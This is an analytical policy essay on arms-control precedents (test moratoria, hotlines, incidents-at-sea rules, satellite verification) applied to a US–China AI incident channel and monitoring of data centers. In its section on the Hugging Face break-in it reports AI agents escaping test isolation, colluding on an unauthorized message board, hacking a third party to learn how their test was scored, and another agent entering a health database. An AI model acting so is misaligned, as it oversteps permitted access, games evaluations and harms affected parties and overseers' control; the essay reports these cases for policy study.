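
In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its old satellites with a missile and left more than 1,500 pieces of trackable debris in orbit. The following April, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would no longer carry out destructive tests of this kind. Other states can easily check whether the United States keeps this commitment, because debris from a test would show up on radar.

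More than 30 countries made the same pledge, and in December 2022 the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9 for a resolution supporting it. Russia and China voted against it. They wanted a treaty against weapons in space, and could reasonably say that the United States had given up very little. The United States had already shown that it could destroy a satellite, and its pledge still allowed it to test lasers, jammers and missiles aimed to miss. Most of the states that joined first had no such missiles. Their support may help establish a norm, but the pledge failed to bring matching restraint from Russia and China, the two countries whose tests the United States most wanted to stop.

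### Testing and warhead limits in 2026

Nuclear testing shows how long restraint can last without a treaty in force. Gorbachev accepted a temporary halt in 1991 and Bush did in 1992, which helped lead to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. The treaty has never taken effect because 44 named countries must all approve it. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Yet by February 2026 Russia had gone 35 years without an announced nuclear test, the United States 33 and China 29.

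A feud like those in the table could end that record. In October 2025 Trump said he had ordered nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary said the tests would not involve nuclear explosions, but Putin asked his officials for proposals on preparing Russian tests. In February 2026 an American official accused China of setting off a small nuclear explosion in June 2020 and using decoupling to hide it. China denied this. The international test-monitoring organization had recorded two tiny seismic events on the day of the alleged test, but they were too small for it to determine their cause. If the United States resumed explosive testing because it had misread an event, Russia and China would then have an actual test to respond to.

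The limits on deployed warheads are more fragile. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, held each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads until it expired on February 5, 2026. In September 2025, Putin had offered to keep to its limits for another year if the United States did too. Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but on the day the treaty expired he called for a better one instead of accepting. A week later, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did.

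That is reciprocal restraint in Schelling's sense, but neither side can check the other's warhead numbers well. Inspections had stopped in 2020 and data exchanges in 2023. Both countries could load spare warheads from storage onto existing missiles, and satellites cannot count the warheads inside a missile.

### What separated success from failure

Lamberth and Scharre explain the success of arms control by how desirable and how feasible it is. A limit is desirable if a weapon has little military value compared with how cruel, indiscriminate or destabilizing people think it is. A limit is feasible if it is clear, states can comply, others can verify that they have, and few countries need to take part. The next table compares the cases on the two points where they differ most.

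| Restraint | Military value given up | Could a rival see a breach? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nuclear tests, 1958 | High | Large tests only | Lasted almost three years |
| Atmospheric tests, 1963 | Moderate, as underground tests continued | Yes | Became a treaty |
| Biological weapons, 1969 | Low for Washington, high for Moscow | No | Became a treaty, which Moscow broke |
| SALT II limits, 1979 | Low | Mostly | Lasted seven years |
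| Tactical nuclear weapons, 1991 | Low by then | Withdrawal partly, destruction hardly | Huge cuts, with a dispute over completion |
| Destructive anti-satellite tests, 2022 | Low for Washington | Yes | Russia and China refused |

Low military value was the best predictor of success, but it had to be low for both sides. The United States gave up biological weapons because it had nuclear weapons, which were better, while Soviet generals wanted both. The second-best predictor was how easily a breach could be detected. The 1963 pledge and the pledge on biological weapons were equally clear, since both ruled out the activity entirely, but only a breach of the 1963 pledge left evidence in the air. The number of countries mattered less than Lamberth and Scharre's account would suggest. France broke the unanimity of the 1958 moratorium but did not end it, because the two superpowers were mainly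 watching each other.

The record probably makes restraint by example look more effective than it was, because governments like to announce what they already intend to do. Bush wanted to get rid of nuclear artillery whatever Gorbachev said. Reagan's military chiefs had few plans that SALT II would have stopped in its first years. The speed and scope of Gorbachev's reply in 1991 are perhaps the best evidence that one side's restraint influenced the other, but he also had his own reasons to bring scattered warheads home.

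### Do informal steps lead to treaties?

Bunn and Holloway see no conflict between reciprocal steps and treaties. In 1998, when the Russian and American legislatures were holding up several treaties, they proposed that the presidents make informal cuts first and codify them later. They report that reciprocal steps have sometimes helped treaty negotiations on the same subject.

Informal restraint sometimes leads to a treaty. One followed within two months in 1963 and within three years of Nixon's announcement, and in both cases diplomats already had a draft. In 1991, informal action replaced a treaty. Nobody had a draft on tactical weapons, and a treaty would have required inspectors to count small warheads in storage, which neither military wanted. Withdrawing thousands of weapons in months was probably worth more than a treaty that might have taken a decade, but it left a dispute about Russian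 compliance that nobody could settle.

Informal steps can also reduce the pressure for a stronger agreement. The Limited Test Ban ended most of the radioactive fallout that had alarmed the public, but underground testing continued for another three decades. A government that wants a binding agreement on AI should therefore have a draft ready before it takes its first informal step, and should be concerned if that step alone satisfies everyone.

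### Three kinds of restraint on AI

Osgood's steps need to be visible to the rival and reversible, and the state that takes them has to be able to withstand the loss if the rival cheats. The main candidates for such steps in AI differ widely in how well they meet these conditions.

| Restraint | Visible to a rival? | Reversible? | Cost if the rival cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules of conduct for autonomous ships and aircraft | Yes, when they meet | Yes, within hours | Usually small |
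| Delaying the release of a capability | Public release, but not secret use | Yes, until release | Lost sales, perhaps a military disadvantage |
| A cap on the largest training runs | Partly | Yes, but not the lost time | Possibly decisive |

Lamberth and Scharre suggest that states could agree on how autonomous naval vessels should behave near other ships, whatever software they run. A captain can see whether a drone boat keeps its distance. The United States could adopt such a rule alone, publish it and watch what Chinese vessels do. They also suggest banning all small armed drones if states fear autonomous swarms, because an observer cannot tell how autonomous a drone is. A ban on all of them would be easier to check but would require states to give up more, since drones without much autonomy have become basic weapons of war. Any rule about behavior is vulnerable to software updates, which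 could change a system's behavior overnight.

**Delayed deployment.** A government could ask its developers to hold back a dangerous capability for three months, and renew the delay if the rival's companies did the same. This is the closest of the three candidates to GRIT because it comes in small installments. A company can also end a delay whenever it likes, but it can't recall a model whose weights people have downloaded. Copies spread quickly even when the developer is careful. Lamberth and Scharre report that open versions of two OpenAI systems, GPT-3 and the image generator DALL·E, appeared after 14 and 15 months. But a rival can see only that the public doesn't have the model, so Beijing might naturally suspect that American intelligence agencies were already using it.

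A cap on training runs most directly addresses the danger that worries people most, but it is the hardest restraint to offer by example. Suppose the United States is six months ahead, as Wildeford and Delaney estimated in 2025, and stops its largest training runs for three months. If China does not follow, the United States loses half its lead. GRIT calls for further steps before giving up, but a second three-month pause would use up the other half. Bush, by contrast, could have kept withdrawing artillery shells for years without a Soviet reply and left the United States no less safe.

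States would find a cap on size easier to accept than a complete stop, because better algorithms would let them keep improving their systems under it. The same progress would gradually weaken the cap, as it would a red line on training compute. Lamberth and Scharre note that in image recognition, the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2021.

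### The case that AI is unlike warheads

Nuclear powers could risk generous gestures because they had far more weapons than they needed. Schelling observed that the United States took the first Soviet satellite calmly in 1957 because its arsenal was so large that no single Soviet achievement could upset the balance. He feared that countries with few arms would be more nervous, since a small advantage would count for more. If a short lead in AI could become overwhelming, as supporters of MAIM believe, governments have no such margin of safety, and each will be afraid to show restraint first. If AI advances gradually and a lead brings only modest advantages, they can experiment more freely.

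AI is also harder to observe than nuclear weapons, and harder to give up. *Reducing Strategic Risks of Advanced Computing Technologies* (Rand, 2023) points out that software leaves no physical object to track, so governments have to rely on their perceptions of what a rival can do, and hype distorts those perceptions. Giving up nuclear artillery did not affect people outside the armed forces, but a limit on advanced AI would affect hospitals, banks and most large companies. Private firms do most of the work on AI, and a president cannot order them to stop as easily as he can order an army to withdraw its nuclear shells.

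In *Behavioral Arms Control and East Asia* (2024), Ulrich Kühn and Heather Williams propose "behavioral arms control," informal initiatives that limit actions likely to cause escalation instead of limiting capabilities. They believe traditional nuclear arms control is dead, partly because partisanship in Congress makes it hard for the United States to conclude treaties and keep them. Their approach would rely on joint or unilateral declarations like those of 1991, cover several kinds of technology at once, and include countries besides the great powers. They hope these steps would serve as a bridge until formal agreements become possible again.

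This approach avoids the problem of counting software. States can agree that nobody should let an autonomous aircraft fly close to another country's early-warning planes without knowing how capable a rival's AI is. The approach may also suit Beijing, which has refused to negotiate limits on its growing nuclear arsenal but takes part in more than a dozen multilateral arms control and nonproliferation arrangements. Lubianetsky adds that Washington could reverse most such declarations with little loss if China ignored them.

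Kühn and Williams admit that the United States and its allies have usually decided which conduct counts as responsible. They cite research suggesting that powerful states prefer informal arrangements because these constrain them less. China may therefore see an American code of good behavior as a way to restrict others, much as it saw the anti-satellite pledge. The United States could reduce this suspicion by also accepting a rule that China proposed, preferably one that is inconvenient for the United States.

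Some steps are useful even if the other state does not respond. Rand wants the United States to set standards for testing AI and to keep systems that fail them out of sensitive military roles. This would make an American accident less likely even if China did nothing, and China would benefit too. *Arms and Influence* makes the same point about equipment that prevents false alarms and unauthorized launches, since such equipment is not part of any competition. A government can begin with these measures at almost no risk, but they reveal little about its intentions. The same is true of an offer to share warnings of AI incidents.

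Rules of conduct also don't address the danger of an AI system escaping its developers' control. That could happen in a company's data center even if every navy followed the rules at sea. To prevent it, states would have to limit what developers build or how they build it.

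## Political pledges and warning channels

By December 2026, the United States and China had made political pledges, such as a promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. They had also agreed to set up a warning channel through which either government could explain an incident that had just happened, such as an AI agent breaking into a foreign network without orders. They have not agreed to the stronger step of limiting what AI developers build.

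A pledge works only if governments keep it, and a rival may not be able to tell whether they do. A warning channel doesn't restrict anyone's conduct. It works if someone calls, someone answers, and the listener believes the caller. Governments can rehearse making and answering the calls.

### Why governments keep agreements informal

In *Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?* (1991), the political scientist Charles Lipson found that states often use agreements without legal force because governments can conclude them quickly, avoid a fight over ratification, keep them out of public view and revise them easily.

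The Cuban missile crisis shows the value of secrecy and speed. On October 27, 1962, Robert Kennedy privately told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the United States would remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey within a few months. When Dobrynin brought him a letter recording the bargain, Kennedy handed it back. A treaty would have exposed the deal to NATO allies and needed the Senate's approval, which there was no time to get. The United States had removed the missiles by the following April.

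Informal agreements are less reliable than treaties. A government that signs a treaty commits itself publicly, so breaking its word does more damage to its reputation. When few people know exactly what two leaders agreed, either leader can more easily deny a breach, and officials who never heard of the agreement can't follow it.

For AI, speed and easy revision matter a good deal. Officials who define a reportable incident in January may want a different definition by summer. Secrecy is less useful because most incidents will begin inside private companies, whose engineers can't follow reporting rules they haven't seen.

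The value of making an agreement legally binding also depends on how tempted governments are to cheat. Neither the United States nor China gains much by hiding a runaway AI agent that might harm both, so a warning channel can probably work without legal force. Legal force matters more for a promise to forgo a military advantage, because governments have more to gain by breaking it.

### The Moscow hotline and the rules at sea

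During the Cuban missile crisis, Washington took nearly twelve hours to receive and decode a long message from Khrushchev. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to install a direct line. It connected teleprinters, not telephones, so that leaders would read each message and have time to think before they replied. Operators sent test messages around the clock.

The hotline was useful in the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. On June 8 Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and the United States sent carrier aircraft toward it. Moscow might have thought the Americans were joining the war against Egypt. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, where the aircraft were going and why, and Kosygin passed the message to Cairo. Soviet ships were following the American fleet, so Moscow could also see for itself what the aircraft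 did.

A hotline can also carry lies. In December 1979, President Jimmy Carter used the US-Soviet hotline to protest against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had invited Soviet troops in. Carter publicly called this false, since the Afghan president who had supposedly invited them had been killed in the invasion. Although the hotline worked, Brezhnev's reply made Carter trust him less.

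The Incidents at Sea Agreement addressed more routine dangers. In May 1967 an American destroyer, the *Walker*, collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days in the Sea of Japan. The 1972 agreement required ships to keep clear of each other, signal their intentions and stop aiming guns and missile launchers at the other side in mock attacks. Each navy would report incidents through its attachés, and officers from both would meet every year to review complaints in private.

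John Lehman, the US Navy secretary, said in 1985 that incidents were far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s. The yearly meetings probably mattered more than the agreement's legal force. An admiral who had to explain a reckless captain to his Soviet counterpart had a reason to discipline the captain. The meetings continued even after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Contact between naval officers helped with accidents and bad seamanship, but it couldn't settle political disputes. In February 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea because the two governments disagreed about whether the Americans had a right to sail through Soviet territorial waters.

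### When Beijing did not pick up

The United States and China have had a hotline between their leaders since 1998 and one between their defense ministries since 2008. Both hotlines have a poor record in emergencies.

On April 1, 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane off Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing there. The US ambassador, Joseph Prueher, was a retired admiral who knew China's military leaders personally, but for hours he and his staff could not get senior officials to take their calls. China held the 24 crew members for 11 days. On February 4, 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon off South Carolina, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin immediately asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. China refused, and its defense ministry later said the United States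 had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

One explanation is that Chinese officials are afraid to speak until the leadership has settled on a position. Another is that Beijing withholds contact as a punishment. It canceled several military dialogues in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and restored them only after Presidents Joe Biden and Xi met in California in November 2023. Some Chinese strategists also fear that safety procedures would encourage American patrols near China's coast by making them less risky. They could object to an AI channel for the same reason if they thought a quick apology would let American companies be careless.

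An AI warning might fare better than Washington's attempts to reach Beijing in 2001 and 2023, when it wanted a political conversation that Beijing found awkward. A message that an American AI agent was loose in a Chinese network would help Beijing protect itself. Beijing would have more reason to stay silent if the agent were Chinese.

### The 2015 pledge on commercial hacking

The closest precedent for an informal US–China agreement on software combined a pledge with a communication channel. In September 2015, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets that would help its companies compete. They did not renounce ordinary espionage. They also agreed to answer each other's requests for help in dealing with malicious hacking, and to set up a hotline for problems with those requests.

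The American security company FireEye reviewed 72 groups that it believed were based in China, and reported in June 2016 that their successful break-ins had dropped from about 60 a month in early 2013 to fewer than 10. But the decline had begun by mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. In May 2014 the United States had indicted five Chinese military officers for hacking. Xi was also reorganizing the armed forces and cracking down on corruption, probably including hacking by officers for private clients. In the weeks before the summit, American officials signaled that they were preparing sanctions. These pressures may have led to both the decline and the pledge, rather than the pledge causing the decline.

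FireEye's count has other limits. An outside company can detect a break-in more easily than it can tell whether the hackers meant to help a Chinese competitor, which was the only purpose the pledge ruled out. Skilled hackers may also have become better at hiding. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said China was well outside the bounds of the agreement, and the next month the United States indicted two men for hacking that it linked to China's Ministry of State Security.

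The pledge still got China to accept a distinction between spying for the state and stealing for companies, which American officials could cite when they accused China in 2018. It probably changed behavior for a time, but Washington had backed it with a credible threat of sanctions, and no comparable threat backs the pledges on AI.

### From Geneva to Washington

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on May 14, 2024, but issued no joint statement. The White House said its delegation had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. Beijing said its delegation had objected to American restrictions on Chinese AI and wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for governing AI. The two governments did not hold a second round before Biden left office.

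Biden and Xi went further in Lima on November 16, 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting, so neither could easily deny it later. They gave up little by agreeing, since no general is known to have wanted to hand that decision to a machine.

Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15, 2026. Four days later, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman announced that the leaders had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The two governments also adopted slightly different versions of a slogan, a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) bases the relationship on "fairness and reciprocity",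 while the Chinese version puts "respect" first. Fudan University (2026) judged that the summit had moved AI into a more pragmatic framework for talks. The specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* thought the promise of the new channels was uncertain.

The dialogue then moved from the diplomats and security officials who had led the Geneva talks to the officials who handle tariffs. Reuters' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng met on September 20 at JPMorgan Chase's New York headquarters. China's commerce ministry called their discussion the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Putting AI under the trade talks gives it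 the attention of two powerful officials who meet often, but it also means a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt the AI dialogue.

Bessent told CNBC that he wanted to start discussing protocols for the main AI risks, including runaway agents and non-state hackers. The Hong Kong financial newspaper 信報財經新聞 reported his remarks in *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*, along with his expectation that senior officials would discuss the subject again in Shenzhen in about two months.

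Xi's state visit to Washington ended on September 25. The White House published its account that night in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China published its own the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes the passages on AI from both.

| Point | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
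| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agree on its "establishment" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The White House said that both sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", as Berkowitz notes, but the Chinese text did not use it. The American wording mostly reflects Trump's dislike of the term "artificial intelligence". Still, most specialists think superintelligence does not exist yet, so an official who took the American text literally could conclude that no incident so far had qualified for the channel. The difference between "by" and "in" matters less, although a meeting in October would have satisfied only the American text.

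The agreement on the channel matters more than these differences, because the two texts describe its purpose in almost the same words. Neither explains what counts as an incident, who would send a warning or what the recipient should do with it. China's foreign ministry said the two governments would also sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, ABC News reported, though it gave few details. On September 28 the ministry said that China was willing to continue the AI dialogue but still wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

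### What happened in Shenzhen

On November 10, Bessent said the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep human judgment "firmly in command". A week later, the governments had not announced a separate date for the November exchange, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in their public statements on who would staff the channel.

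Trump and Xi met on November 19. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi called for better communication on safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. It also reports that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship. It does not mention a round of the AI dialogue, the incident channel or an agreement on military AI.

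Bessent described such an agreement on television the next day. According to AsiaOne, he said the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". Later in the interview he put it differently: "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

Those are two different promises. The first would cover a ship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles, which many navies already have. The second would allow both that gun and a swarm of drones that chooses its own targets once a general has ordered the attack. "Involved" is a weak word in either promise, since a person who only rubber-stamps a decision would count as involved. If the leaders meant the second, they gave up almost nothing, because no government plans to let software start a war.

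The Lima pledge appeared in both governments' accounts. Bessent's account is the only basis for the Shenzhen pledge, so for now it is better evidence of what US officials believe they heard than of what China has promised. Xi's sentence about human control is compatible with Bessent's account but much vaguer. The two governments could clear this up by publishing one agreed sentence.

It is also unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported that the next round would be in November. The leaders discussed AI that month, so either government could count their meeting as that round. But by early December, neither appears to have published an agenda, a list of participants or a result for a separate session of officials. The practical questions about the channel were probably still open.

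Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. AsiaOne expects the meeting to cover tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods from each side and the fate of the tariff truce, which the leaders extended by two months in September. There seems to be no public plan for AI. If officials have to settle the truce in Miami, they could easily put off defining an AI incident until 2027.

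### Wider declarations on military AI

Governments have also tried to set standards for military AI without a treaty. In February 2023 the United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which asks states to test military AI thoroughly, put senior officials in charge of the most consequential uses and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. More than 50 states endorsed it, but China and Russia did not. An early version also called for human control over nuclear weapons, but the United States removed that part before other states signed. Also in February 2023, the Netherlands and South Korea began a separate series of summits on responsible military AI. China joined a general call to action at the first summit, in The Hague, but declined to endorse the more specific "Blueprint for Action" in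 Seoul in 2024, which about 60 states supported. At the third, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final document, and both the United States and China declined. The two countries that matter most have stopped endorsing the summit texts as these have become more specific, which makes the bilateral pledges more valuable even though they contain less.

### Testing the channel on the Hugging Face break-in

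OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills in July 2026, two months before Washington and Beijing agreed on the incident channel. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test.

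If the channel had existed, Washington would have had to call Beijing, since Bessent has said that each government should swiftly notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models. But Washington could have passed on only what OpenAI had told it. A California law passed in 2025 gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. A government that learned of an incident after two weeks could still write a useful report, but any warning would probably come too late.

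It is also unclear who would answer a call. Bessent and He Lifeng negotiated the channel, but the staff of a finance minister and a vice premier are poorly placed to handle a computer intrusion overnight. Both countries have cybersecurity centers that handle such intrusions every day. These centers could pass on technical warnings immediately while their superiors decided what to say politically, which might also avoid the reluctance that left American calls unanswered in 2001.

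**The threshold.** Chinese developers, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, distribute their models through Hugging Face. If the agents had tampered with those files during the break-in, the damage could have spread to everyone who downloaded them. Washington might still have thought the break-in did not concern Beijing, because Hugging Face is an American company. The table shows how four possible thresholds would have applied.

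| Washington warns Beijing if | Hugging Face | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| An agent escapes its test environment | Warn | Many warnings, which expose companies' weaknesses |
| An agent breaks into someone else's system | Warn | Many cases that do not concern Beijing |
| An agent may have harmed Chinese interests | Warn, if officials knew who used the platform | Officials must judge before they have the facts |
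| The developer cannot stop the agent | Probably no warning | The warning may come too late |

The third is the most promising, and nuclear safety offers a model for it. In April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing in public about the explosion at Chernobyl until monitors in Sweden had detected the fallout. That September, states adopted a convention that requires a country to notify others of a nuclear accident if radiation could cross a border and affect their safety. It took effect in October. Governments can conclude a treaty within months when they are frightened and agree on what they want.

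In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other immediately about any accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk starting a war. The country that owned the weapon also had to do everything it could to make it harmless. The agreement settled who should call, when, and who should act afterward. For the AI channel, at most the first of these has a public answer. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche makes a similar criticism in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, arguing that without shared criteria and a common understanding of how to respond, one side could still misread a technical event as an attack.

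The most useful warning would help Beijing find the agents and lock them out. It would include the addresses they were operating from, the passwords they had stolen, the software flaws they were exploiting, and whether they were still running. Washington would hesitate to share the flaws because Chinese hackers could use them too. It would also know very little in the first hours. METR did not publish its account of the message board and the agents' motives until August. In an honest early warning, Washington might have told Beijing only that an American company's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and that nobody was yet sure how many there were or what they were trying to do.

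If the agents broke into a Chinese ministry, Beijing would have more reason to doubt Washington's explanation. A spy agency caught doing this would also say that its software had acted on its own. The explanation would sound even less likely if Washington added, truthfully, that 700 agents had been trying to find out how their test was being scored.

The timing of the warning could make it more believable. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 20 percent chance that such an intrusion is deliberate. If Washington explains itself only after Beijing complains, it might claim an accident after 80 percent of real accidents but also after 40 percent of deliberate operations. Beijing's suspicion should then fall only to about 11 percent. A warning sent before Beijing notices the intrusion is far stronger evidence of an accident, because it lets Beijing close the hole. If Washington would send one after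 half of all accidents but only 2 percent of deliberate operations, Beijing's suspicion should fall to 1 percent.

A channel also has a drawback, because it makes Washington's silence much more suspicious. On the same figures, if Beijing finds the agents first and has heard nothing, its suspicion should rise from 20 percent to about 33 percent. A government that sets up a warning line therefore needs to make its companies report quickly, or it may look guilty when it is merely uninformed. OpenAI's agent got into the Australian health database in June 2026, roughly three months before Australia's prime minister disclosed it. If the database had been Chinese, a delay that long could have done a lot of damage.

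Washington could also support its explanation by acting in ways that a spy agency would avoid. In September, Bessent publicly blamed the Hugging Face break-in on OpenAI's management instead of "a bunch of agents", and said that the laboratories could slow down whenever they liked. In November, California sued OpenAI over the break-in, the *Los Angeles Times* reported. A government that had ordered an operation would not usually want a court to examine the records. However, California acts independently of Washington, and Beijing might not recognize that.

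### Do unchecked pledges give false comfort?

Critics of informal arms control argue that a promise nobody can check is worse than none, because it reassures the public and lets leaders avoid doing more. The pledges on AI can be criticized on these grounds, since neither government can easily see whether the other is keeping them. Bessent called the Shenzhen agreement one of the major achievements of Trump's trip to Asia, and an official who believes that is less likely to press for anything stronger.

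The harm from a broken pledge depends on whether the other side lowered its guard. The United States does not seem to have dropped any defense because of the Lima pledge, so it would be no worse off if China broke it. The 2015 pledge was more dangerous because it led Washington to hold back sanctions it had been preparing. A pledge to limit training runs would be more dangerous still if the United States slowed down and China did not. The objection is therefore weakest against the promises governments have actually made, mainly because those promises are so modest.

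Warning channels can be useful even when neither side trusts the other's promises. Kelly and colleagues argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before the first AI crisis. Officials who already know each other can tell an unusual message from a routine one, and they know whom to call. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, cited by EconoTimes, suggests starting with non-sensitive technical information, though he warns that distrust could hinder even that. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, quoted by ABC News, sees the working-level contacts agreed in September as an effort to make the relationship less dependent on the two leaders.

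This is a good argument for frequent contact, but the American record with China shows that an agreed channel can give false comfort too. In 2001 and 2023 Washington had reason to think it could reach Beijing quickly, and it was wrong. Unlike a pledge, though, a channel can be tested in a drill, where a failure does no harm. American officials could send a test warning on a random night each month and time the reply. If Beijing took nine hours to answer, or stopped answering whenever Washington sold arms to Taiwan, the Americans would know not to rely on the channel in an emergency. Chinese officials could learn the same about Washington.

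Real warnings about minor incidents would be better practice than drills, because each side could later check the other's warnings against its own investigators' findings. If Washington reported ten small intrusions accurately, Beijing would have some reason to believe its eleventh report, but not much, because a government planning a serious attack could still be honest about trivial ones. Even so, if a warning included a list of stolen passwords, a suspicious Chinese official could use it to lock out the agents before arguing about American motives.

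## Monitoring and verification before an agreement

When Washington sends a warning through the incident channel, Beijing learns only what Washington decides to reveal. Each government can also gather information itself. *Monitoring* means learning about a rival without its help, for example by photographing its data centers from orbit. *Transparency* means the rival voluntarily discloses information, such as a list of its largest sites. *Verification* means checking whether a state is keeping to a stated limit, using methods the other side has reason to trust.

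States can adopt monitoring and transparency measures without an agreement. Verification requires a limit to check compliance against, but one government could announce that limit on its own. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) says that the political feasibility of AI agreements can depend on whether states can verify them, which is a reason to work on verification methods before negotiations begin.

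### How the superpowers came to accept satellites

In July 1955 President Eisenhower proposed "Open Skies," under which American and Soviet aircraft would photograph each other's territory. *From U-2 to CORONA* (Sislin and Caddell, 2017) recounts that Khrushchev rejected this as an espionage plot. Eisenhower then sent U-2 spy planes over the Soviet Union without permission, until a Soviet missile brought one down in May 1960. That August the American satellite program CORONA returned its first photographs of Soviet territory, and Moscow did not protest.

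The Soviet Union had set the precedent for satellite overflight in 1957, when it sent Sputnik over other countries without asking them. At a summit in Paris soon after the U-2 incident, Khrushchev said he objected only to flights with a man on board. In July 1963 he told the Belgian statesman Paul-Henri Spaak that it was possible to photograph the whole of the United States, and that he assumed the Americans were doing the same to the Soviet Union. In public, however, his government asked the United Nations that September to prohibit intelligence satellites.

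In January 1964 U. Alexis Johnson, a senior State Department official, sent other American officials a secret memorandum, *Possible Disclosure of Satellite Reconnaissance*. According to the memorandum, the Soviets were ready "for the moment" to live with American satellites, partly because they had no feasible way to stop them and were probably running their own.

Some American officials wanted to formalize the arrangement. In June 1964 the US arms control agency suggested an international organization to store photographs from American and Soviet satellites. The CIA preferred "the tacit acceptance now prevailing" to the risk that official disclosure would provoke Moscow, according to its *Meeting on Disclosure of U.S. Satellite Reconnaissance Program and Capabilities* (1964).

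The two governments returned to the subject when they began negotiating limits on missiles. The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites* reports that by December 1970 they had an implied understanding that neither would interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately conceal things in ways that departed from its established building practices. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 put both rules in writing. It referred to satellites and other remote sensors as "national technical means" so that neither side had to admit what it was flying.

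The superpowers had therefore tolerated each other's satellites for about a decade before any treaty protected them. It helped that both had satellites, and that a camera in orbit can't damage what it photographs. Khrushchev also believed he could still hide what mattered. In 1962 he told the American ambassador that satellite pictures showed factories, but not what the factories made.

### What would non-interference mean for AI?

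*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes a draft AI treaty that copies the ABM Treaty's rule on non-interference. The United States and China could tacitly follow the same rule now. Neither would blind satellites that photograph its data centers or disguise a data center as something else. Scher and colleagues also advise governments not to build covert data centers, because these would make a later agreement harder to reach.

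The rule against unusual concealment is harder to apply to data centers, because they have no settled design. In hot countries, developers often put electrical substations indoors, where satellites can't see them. Some companies generate their own power, which leaves no record with a utility. A government that wanted to hide a site could do both and claim ordinary engineering reasons. The rule might have to cover only obvious disguises, such as a false warehouse built over a data center.

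Hacking a laboratory to monitor its work is more like flying a U-2 through another country's airspace than observing it by satellite. Someone who breaks in to see how far a project has advanced can also steal or damage the model, and the victim can't tell what the intruder intends. The Chinese government would therefore have no reason to accept American hacking even if it accepted American satellites.

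### What outsiders can see

**Construction.** Large data centers are easy to monitor by satellite during construction. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares announcements about a 100-megawatt (MW) site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with satellite images. The developer, Khazna, said on April 21, 2025, that the steel structures were complete. An image from April 3 showed unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. A rival that relied on press releases would have overestimated the project's progress by about four months. Since most data centers take 18 to 30 months from planning to opening, satellites give plenty of notice of new capacity.

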